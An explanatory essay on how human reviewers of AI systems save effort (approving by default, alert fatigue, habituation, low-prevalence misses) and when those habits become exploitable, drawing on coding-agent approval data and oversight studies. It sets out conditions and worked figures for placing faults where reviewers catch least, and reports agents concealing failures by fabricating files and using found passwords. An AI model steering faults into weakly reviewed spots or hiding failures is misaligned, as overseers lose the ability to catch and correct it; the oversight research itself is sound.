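# How reviewers' shortcuts make AI oversight predictable, and whether AI models can exploit them

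## What reviewers of AI systems do, and when a habit becomes exploitable

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do. A reviewer is a person who does this checking and can accept or reject the result. An oversight protocol is the set of rules for what reviewers check, which of them check it, when they do so, and what follows from their verdict. Companies and lawmakers both rely on such review. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the Act also calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

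Reviewers have limited time, so they save effort where they can. A convenience habit is an effort-saving way of reviewing that the reviewer repeats regardless of how risky the item is. Many of these habits only make reviews slightly less accurate. Some also make it predictable which faults reviewers will miss, and then it matters whether the system under review could come to produce faults of that kind.

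### Where people review AI

Some review takes place while a model is still in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people often being able to recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and adjust the original model so that its answers score well. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model reduces the amount of costly human input, and that choosing between two answers avoids the inconsistency of asking people for numerical scores. However, the reward model can also carry over the raters' habits to a great many answers that no person ever reads.

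Other reviewers supervise an AI agent while it works. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or using other software. An approval prompt pauses the agent until the reviewer allows or refuses one action. The reviewer is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so each refusal delays their own work.

Reviewers also inspect finished work, above all computer code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them Microsoft employees. These developers set limits before a task and planned it with the agent, but they rarely watched the agent run. Most of what they said about oversight concerned checking the result. They found this hard because they had not written the code, there was so much of it, and every correction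 could change something elsewhere and require another review.

Two numbers measure how well any of these reviewers performs. The catch rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags or rejects. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If one item in a hundred is faulty (a prevalence of 1%), a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches nothing.

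### Why saving effort is normal

The standard account of good-enough decisions comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In the Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described how people form an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option ought to be, and stop searching at the first option that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. With experience, the aspiration level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. People can actually make decisions this way, whereas classical theory assumed a decision-maker who knows every option, can work out the consequences of each, and picks the best.

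Satisficing can be reasonable, because checking takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces a long line of argument that reasoning which looks deficient when those demands are ignored may look sound once they are counted. A reviewer who satisfices searches for faults and stops after reaching a certain amount of reassurance, called the aspiration level. A developer who reads every line of a throwaway prototype has probably put more effort into checking than the prototype warrants.

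Simon also described a related shortcut, in which people replace an abstract goal with a tangible one whose achievement they can observe. The developers in the Microsoft study did this constantly. They could not easily establish that code was correct, so they checked that it passed its tests and treated that as correctness. They assumed that an agent had done what its plan described. They skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

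Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, then settled on calling them necessary adaptations, "not lazy shortcuts". That seems fair to the developers, but the habits may still be risky, because a sensible response to an impossible workload can leave a predictable gap in review.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the operator mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because manual skills fade without practice and an operator who has only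 been watching lacks a working understanding of the plant's current state when something unusual goes wrong.

More fundamentally, Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor of an automatic system "has been given an impossible task." A company installs such a system because it decides faster and more accurately than a person and weighs more factors. The person therefore cannot verify the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear on what basis a human should accept or reject them.

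The half-hour limit may not carry over to AI agents, because it comes from people watching for rare signals, and reading code is a different activity. An approval prompt also requires the reviewer to act, which a quiet dial does not. But Bainbridge pointed out that requiring an action doesn't guarantee attention. Plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the whole pattern now applies to agents, and that using them for a long time erodes the skills needed to oversee them.

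Users' own reports are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, 31.8% of survey respondents said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. The true share may be higher, because people do not always notice when their attention drops. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and several had recognised a lapse only after an output turned out to be plainly wrong. Others knew they were paying less attention, including one who said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

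### Random error and regular error

Reviewers' random mistakes are less worrying than systematic ones because they average out over enough raters and comparisons. RLHF relies on this. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the method assumes that human judgements, suitably combined, give a valid training signal, yet most of the major papers on it do not report how far their raters agreed. Even good agreement would not show that the judgements were right, because raters who all skip the same difficult check will make the same mistakes.

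Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts the difference into a formula. The usual model of human comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, says that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference in their value, Δ. The log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it) simply equal Δ. Xing's version is

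log-odds = η + β × Δ

where β measures how much attention the rater gives to this particular comparison, and η is a leaning that has nothing to do with value, such as a taste for a familiar format.

Suppose one answer is much better than the other, with Δ = 2. With full attention (β = 1) and no leaning, raters choose it 88% of the time. If the flaw in the worse answer is hard to spot and attention falls to a tenth, they choose it 55% of the time. Raters paying full attention also choose the better answer 55% of the time when the two are nearly equal, with Δ = 0.2. Developers using the standard method would conclude in both cases that the answers are about equally good, which is badly wrong for the first pair.

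Xing proves that choices alone, however many are collected, cannot in general separate value from attention and leaning. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, show some sign of this problem. They contain more circular patterns (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) than chance would produce, and no single score per model can represent these patterns. Uneven attention would explain them, though differences in voters' tastes might too.

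### Three conditions for exploitability

A regular error is still only a weakness in the review. It becomes an exploitable regularity when three conditions hold together:

- The catch rate varies with some feature of the item or of the moment of review.
- The system under review can sense that feature, in the sense that information about it reaches the system.
- The system can change the feature.

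Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's catch rate varied with how visible a defect was. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that returned correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often while highly confident. An agent that runs the checks itself has information about whether a fault will show, and because it writes the code, it also has some influence over whether the fault shows. The experimenters arranged the defects, so the study shows a gap in human review but doesn't show an agent exploiting it.

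Many habits fail one of the conditions. A reviewer may be less careful late on a Friday, but a system cannot exploit this if it doesn't know the time and cannot influence when its work is reviewed. A model does, however, control the length of the answers it writes.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that short items make up 80% of everything a team reviews and that reviewers catch 90% of the faults in them. Long items make up the other 20%, and there reviewers catch only 20%. If faults are equally common in both, the overall catch rate is

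0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

If all the faults move into long items, the catch rate falls to 20%, even though the reviewers haven't changed. Out of every 100 faults, 80 then get through instead of 24. If only half the faults are in long items, the catch rate still falls to 55%.

A second team might also catch 76% of faults but miss the rest at random, regardless of length. Moving the faults would not change its catch rate. Both teams have the same average catch rate on ordinary work, but only the first has a gap that a system could exploit.

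The average catch rate can also stay high after reviewers start missing more of the real faults. A manager might test the first team with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among the real items. If the manager spreads them evenly across the stream, the team will score 76% both before and after the real faults have moved. Extra training that brought the team to a perfect score on short items would raise its test score to 84%, but the team would still catch only 20% of the real faults.

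### Two routes to exploitation

Training alone could concentrate faults where reviewers are weak, without any intention on the model's part. If developers reward whatever reviewers approve, then with the same figures, a faulty short item earns a reward 10% of the time and a faulty long one 80% of the time, or eight times as often. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model needs no concept of a reviewer, because the pattern of approvals already reflects where reviewers are weak. Correct work also earns approval, and does so more reliably, which counteracts this effect. Training should therefore favour hidden faults most on tasks where producing something that looks right is easier for the model than producing something that is right.

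Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop of this kind for agents. Tired overseers approve quickly, and developers count the approvals as success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the next round of oversight. They write, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." Their position paper presents the loop as a possibility, and experiments are needed to show whether training has this effect.

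The other route is deliberate. While doing a task, a model might reason about its reviewer, using general knowledge of how people check work or the verdicts it has received so far, and shape its output accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues also raise this possibility, and cite research in which agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for instance by fabricating a file. Such concealment is worrying, but it doesn't show that models exploit reviewers' habits, because an agent can hide a failure without knowing what its reviewer tends to skip. Research on AI control, which develops safeguards for models that may be uncooperative, treats human review time as scarce.

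The two routes would leave different evidence. If a model reasons about its reviewer, some of that reasoning may appear in what it writes before acting, where an auditor could look for it. A model that has only drifted towards whatever got approved may not have written any such reasoning, so the auditor would have to look at where its faults occur.

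## Approving by default

The easiest way to deal with an approval prompt is to say yes. Some of the best data on how often people do this come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For most of its history, the default settings required users to approve each command and each file change.

### How often users say yes

In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The refusal rate had therefore more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands, and the mix of prompts had probably changed because many users had arranged to see fewer of them.

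One way to approve by default is to write a standing "allow" rule, which lets every command of a certain kind run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same because an interpreter runs whatever script it receives. Users can also switch the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. In all, 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

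With a standing rule, the user decides on many commands before seeing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon may only be annoyed by the prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

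### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic suggests that Claude Code's 97% approval rate means many users are clicking by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the high rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who refuses only that one, approves 99.9% of prompts, which is almost the same as the 100% approved by a reviewer who never reads them. Claude Code's users refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, so by this measure they look more cautious than the perfect reviewer. At least 29 of those refusals would be of harmless actions, presumably ones the user thought pointless or mistaken.

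Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent describes what it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic added the feature partly because users were tuning out repeated prompts. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, so they are clearly willing to object when they have something substantial to read. But the gap alone doesn't show that they review plans more carefully, because a plan contains many more decisions to disagree with than a single command does, and sending one back is an ordinary way to improve it. To compare users' vigilance, we would need to know how many plans and how many commands deserved to be refused.

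In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers who use coding agents reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

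Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users hear more of these stories and approve more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, but they suggest that the habit is common even among people who have heard about the risks.

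### One dangerous command per session

Approval rates and self-reports don't show the catch rate, which Anthropic measured in an experiment described in its August post. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command caused no damage.

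Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Although the decline is steep, tiredness can explain only a small part of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even when they were fresh. They were probably not approving blindly, however. If they refused ordinary prompts about 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, they were still four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. The 3% figure is a guess for these testers, because the post doesn't give their refusal rate for harmless prompts.

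The 13.6% may not apply to everyday work. The testers had none of their own files, projects or customers at stake, and someone paid to work in a disposable environment may reasonably assume that nothing there needs protecting. People who could lose a week's work would presumably look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result too. It published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with automated review as the default, and poor human performance supports that decision. None of this makes the count of 143 wrong, but the count covers only one setting.

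### When skipping the check pays

Approving without reading can be the sensible choice for an individual prompt. A check is worth making if it saves more time on average than it takes, and the saving is

expected saving = prevalence × catch rate × loss.

Suppose that a proper check takes 20 seconds, that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that a check catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and that each one that gets through costs two hours of repair. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so a check saves

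0.001 × 0.9 × 7,200 = 6.5 seconds.

Checking takes 20 seconds and saves 6.5 seconds on average, so skipping the check is better. If the loss is ten hours, the average saving rises to 32 seconds and checking is better. The two options are equal when the loss is a little over six hours.

Whether a check is worth the time depends on whose time is counted. The developer spends the 20 seconds, but an employer or a customer may lose the ten hours. The developer then has little reason to check, even though they would all be better off overall if the developer did. A tester in a disposable environment has almost nothing to lose, so no check is worth making.

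Reviewers can do much better than either rule by choosing what to check, roughly as a sensible developer does on seeing a command that deletes files. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 prompts look as though they could do serious harm, and that the one dangerous prompt is always among them. If approving it loses two hours, each check within that group saves about 130 seconds on average. Checking only those 50 prompts takes 1,000 seconds and saves 6,480. Checking all 1,000 would take 20,000 seconds and save no more.

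These calculations all treat the prevalence of danger as fixed. That assumption fails if the reviewed party can influence when danger appears. Suppose the dangerous prompt is now among the 950 that look harmless. The reviewer still spends 1,000 seconds on the other 50 but catches nothing dangerous. The overall prevalence is still 1 in 1,000, so a reviewer who repeats the original calculation gets the same answer and sees no reason to change.

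Dangerous prompts can also become more common because nobody is checking. If they become five times as common, at 1 in 200, a check is worth 32 seconds even when the loss is only two hours, so skipping it is no longer the right choice. A reviewer who approves without reading may be slow to notice the change.

Whether the prevalence of dangerous actions really depends on the reviewer is determined by why the agent takes them. In its spring account, Anthropic distinguished four causes. An agent may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may also be overeager, for instance by using a password it happened to find to finish the job. Neither cause has any obvious connection with the reviewer's habits, so the simple calculation is a fair approximation for both, unless training has built such a connection. The third cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider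 plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. The outsider has good reason to prefer actions that people approve without much scrutiny. The fourth is a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own, which would have the same reason. Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this fourth cause in practice.

A reviewer who approves everything is not exploitable in the sense used here, because the catch rate is zero everywhere and a system has no difference to learn. Exploitable patterns come from uneven review, as when people check plans carefully but not commands, or when a standing rule exempts one kind of command and leaves the others under review. An agent often has some choice about which kind of command to use for a task. When auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest of these rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

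### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

The calculation assumed that a careful check catches 90% of dangerous prompts, however rare they are. Research on visual search suggests that this is too optimistic, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

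Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's ordinary screening workload, where one of 14 radiologists read each added case. They added the cases slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session lasting about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

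The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those tumours were visible enough. The weakness of the design is that the setting changed along with the prevalence. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

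The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which splits performance into sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion, or decision threshold, is how much evidence the person needs before calling something a target. A person with a higher threshold misses more targets and gives fewer false alarms, even though their sensitivity is the same.

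A higher threshold can be a rational response to rarity. To keep the total cost of errors down, a reviewer with prevalence p should reject an item only when the evidence favours "dangerous" over "harmless" by a factor of more than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, this factor is 1 when half the items are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. A reviewer should therefore let more ambiguous items through when danger is rare, unless a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening and often is with a destructive command.

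*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.8 on a standardised scale, a large shift, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The size of the effect may be inflated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The radiologists' figures also fit the theory imperfectly. Their false alarms fell only from 27% to 20%, which could be chance, and the standard formulas applied to these rates give a somewhat lower sensitivity in the clinic as well as a higher threshold.

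People became even more reluctant to report a target when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing had been there. Approval prompts may have a similar effect. Each time a user approves a command and nothing goes wrong, the approval looks correct, and users may not discover the harm from a bad approval until much later.

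A recent experiment points to a different cause, mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. On a quarter of the trials, they then asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The two explanations may apply in different conditions, since Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and the threshold shift is weaker without it. Penalizing misses more heavily might help when a reviewer sees a warning sign but discounts it because their threshold is too high. It might help less when the reviewer's mind is elsewhere, since they may never take the sign in.

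The rarity of the dangerous command may explain the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, since a study with many more unwelcome actions found a much higher rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt and approved about 73% of prompts overall.

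The contrast is in the direction rarity would predict, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute it to rarity. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command in the middle of other work. Even at a prevalence of about 1%, radiologists still found 70% of cancers. Rarity probably contributed to the testers' misses but is unlikely to account for most of them.

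### Neglect or a different way of supervising

Experienced users approve even more freely than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more, which suggests they aren't simply complacent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

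Some of this is surely right. A person who must approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Human interventions can also become less frequent while the agent's work improves. Among Anthropic's staff, they fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Other explanations could produce much the same figures, and Anthropic acknowledges several of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Everyone starts on manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval is just users discovering that they can change the setting. Both curves also average all users with a given amount of experience, so the extra interruptions could come from people who still approve by hand. And 9% is a low rate. The Decoder's *AI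 agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted that more than 90% of the time, even experienced users don't intervene.

If automatic approval were part of a deliberate change of method, people who give agents more autonomy should compensate elsewhere. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how they handled the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. None of the 110 combinations they tested linked more autonomy to greater use of safeguards. These results suggest that developers weren't compensating, at least through the prompts and safeguards that the survey covered.

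In the same survey, however, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is evidence against simple neglect. The most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's records of real interruptions show a similar pattern. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

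Experienced users therefore do seem to supervise differently, but mostly to keep the work on course rather than to catch dangerous commands. Anthropic became more cautious about supervising by interruption in May, when it wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that this approach "too is fallible". It relies on users being technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent drifts, which gets harder as the agent's commands grow more ambitious. Interruption can also come too late. A user who stops a bad refactoring halfway through may lose little, but a command that deletes a database or sends out a password may finish before anyone has read it.

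## How scrutiny falls as requests repeat

Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often the more prompts they had already seen. Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a clash with another medicine, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. Doctors override most of these warnings. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which means that doctors respond less to warnings as they see more of them or see the same ones repeated.

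### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue can come from overload or desensitisation. In overload, people receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, so they respond to a smaller share of them. In desensitisation, people respond less to a particular alert because they have seen it so often, even if they have plenty of time. Sending fewer useless alerts should relieve overload, while desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

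Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five.

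If overload was the cause, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The researchers couldn't judge more than a million alerts by hand, so they counted repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert that the clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

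The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative differences, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% in the first case and 18% in the second. Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues.

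This evidence favours overload, but it compares different clinicians, so it doesn't show one clinician's acceptance falling as reminders increase. Some of the 30% drop may also occur because clinicians act on a fixed number of reminders at each visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the number acted on stayed fixed, one more reminder would cut the share accepted by 24%, even if the clinician read every one. That would still be a limit on capacity, but a different problem from failing to notice a warning.

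Clinicians may also dismiss a repeated reminder because they had a good reason to decline it the first time, and that reason probably still applies. Those who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders to look for desensitisation, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. Only one followed that pattern, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had presumably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The other five gave no clear support for desensitisation.

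However, six reminders are not many, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so they may have stopped responding to the format long before the new ones arrived. In an earlier randomised study by Embi and Leonard, which the researchers cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

### When ignoring an alert is right

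Ignoring a useless alert is not an error, so a high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are making mistakes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In many of the studies, experts also checked overrides against patients' records and clinical guidelines, and the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

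One of those studies shows that the override rate can be misleading, because doctors handled one kind of warning far worse even though they overrode it less often. They overrode 77% of warnings about drug allergies and 60% of warnings about drug interactions. But the experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the interaction overrides. Doctors therefore mistakenly overrode about 6% of all allergy warnings and 53% of all interaction warnings.

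Recent figures from a large hospital in Alabama are more extreme. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers there received in 2023 and found that they overrode 98.9%. Most of the alerts were probably unnecessary. Only about 10% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, while the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy.

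Even so, the prescribers do not seem to have been sorting good alerts from bad. They overrode 98.5% of alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction and 98.9% of those that listed milder ones. They also overrode 98.8% of alerts for drugs that the hospital had no record of the patient ever taking. Some physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and enter a meaningless override reason, such as the default option. Most of their overrides may well have been correct, but someone who overrode every alert would have been correct just as often.

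The harm from this habit is hard to measure. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, which found that harm was infrequent. Masud and colleagues cite other research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. Both findings can be true if the harm is concentrated in the small share of overrides that were mistakes.

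Experts could check a sample of approved commands in the same way, to learn whether users of a coding agent are approving too much.

### How attention to repeated warnings fades

Experiments on computer security warnings avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenters decide in advance which warnings deserve a response. They study habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence.

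In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed three apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had built but pretended not to control. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as the ability to delete their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on the list.

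At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, sometimes with animation, still rejected 76%. Varying the appearance therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

The decline happened even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Rarity of danger can't explain it either, since more than a third of the warnings were for dangerous apps. At least part of the decline must have come from how the students attended to the warnings, because a new colour or animation made them more likely to reject dangerous apps despite giving no information about an app's risk. Some students may also have reasonably concluded that the apps were safe, since those who installed a dangerous one suffered no harm.

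The same researchers also measured attention directly. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day, for five days, in a brain scanner with an eye tracker. Each day they saw 40 different warnings four times each and rated how serious each one was. Activity in the brain's visual-processing regions fell with repetition. The average number of points their eyes settled on in each image also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the last. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance varied. In the field experiment, students were also more likely to reject a dangerous app after a day or more without warnings, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

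*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the scanner experiment, concludes that habituation is an automatic brain response and not "willful carelessness". The scans alone can't establish that people become worse at protecting themselves, because a person needs fewer glances at a picture they remember and may lose nothing by looking less. The field experiment matters more here because it measured decisions.

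People seem to habituate to warnings about as readily as to other images. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, but their response faded about as quickly for warnings as for screenshots. Activity rose with repetition in regions that other studies have linked to inattention. This fits Dewis and colleagues' finding that mind wandering accounts for many missed targets.

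The command inside an approval prompt changes from one request to the next, but people can habituate to the frame and miss the change. *When information security depends on font size* notes that people can habituate even to warnings they have never seen, if those warnings resemble familiar notifications. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment also appeared in a familiar box, which may be one reason so few testers refused it.

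This research relies on small samples, mostly of students. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Busse and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on habituation to warnings and apparently did not reproduce the original result. They had added a financial incentive and changed the statistical test, so it's unclear whether the original effect was unreliable or whether money kept people attentive.

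### Two studies of AI-written code

Code review gives more direct evidence of how people check AI systems. Developers and agents usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which other people can comment on, approve or send back before someone merges it. Two 2026 studies of pull requests on GitHub, a code-sharing site, seem to conflict on whether scrutiny of agents is falling.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and who wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. When the researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, they found that the average number of comments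 on particular lines of code was 22% lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, at 0.79 per review compared with 1.01.

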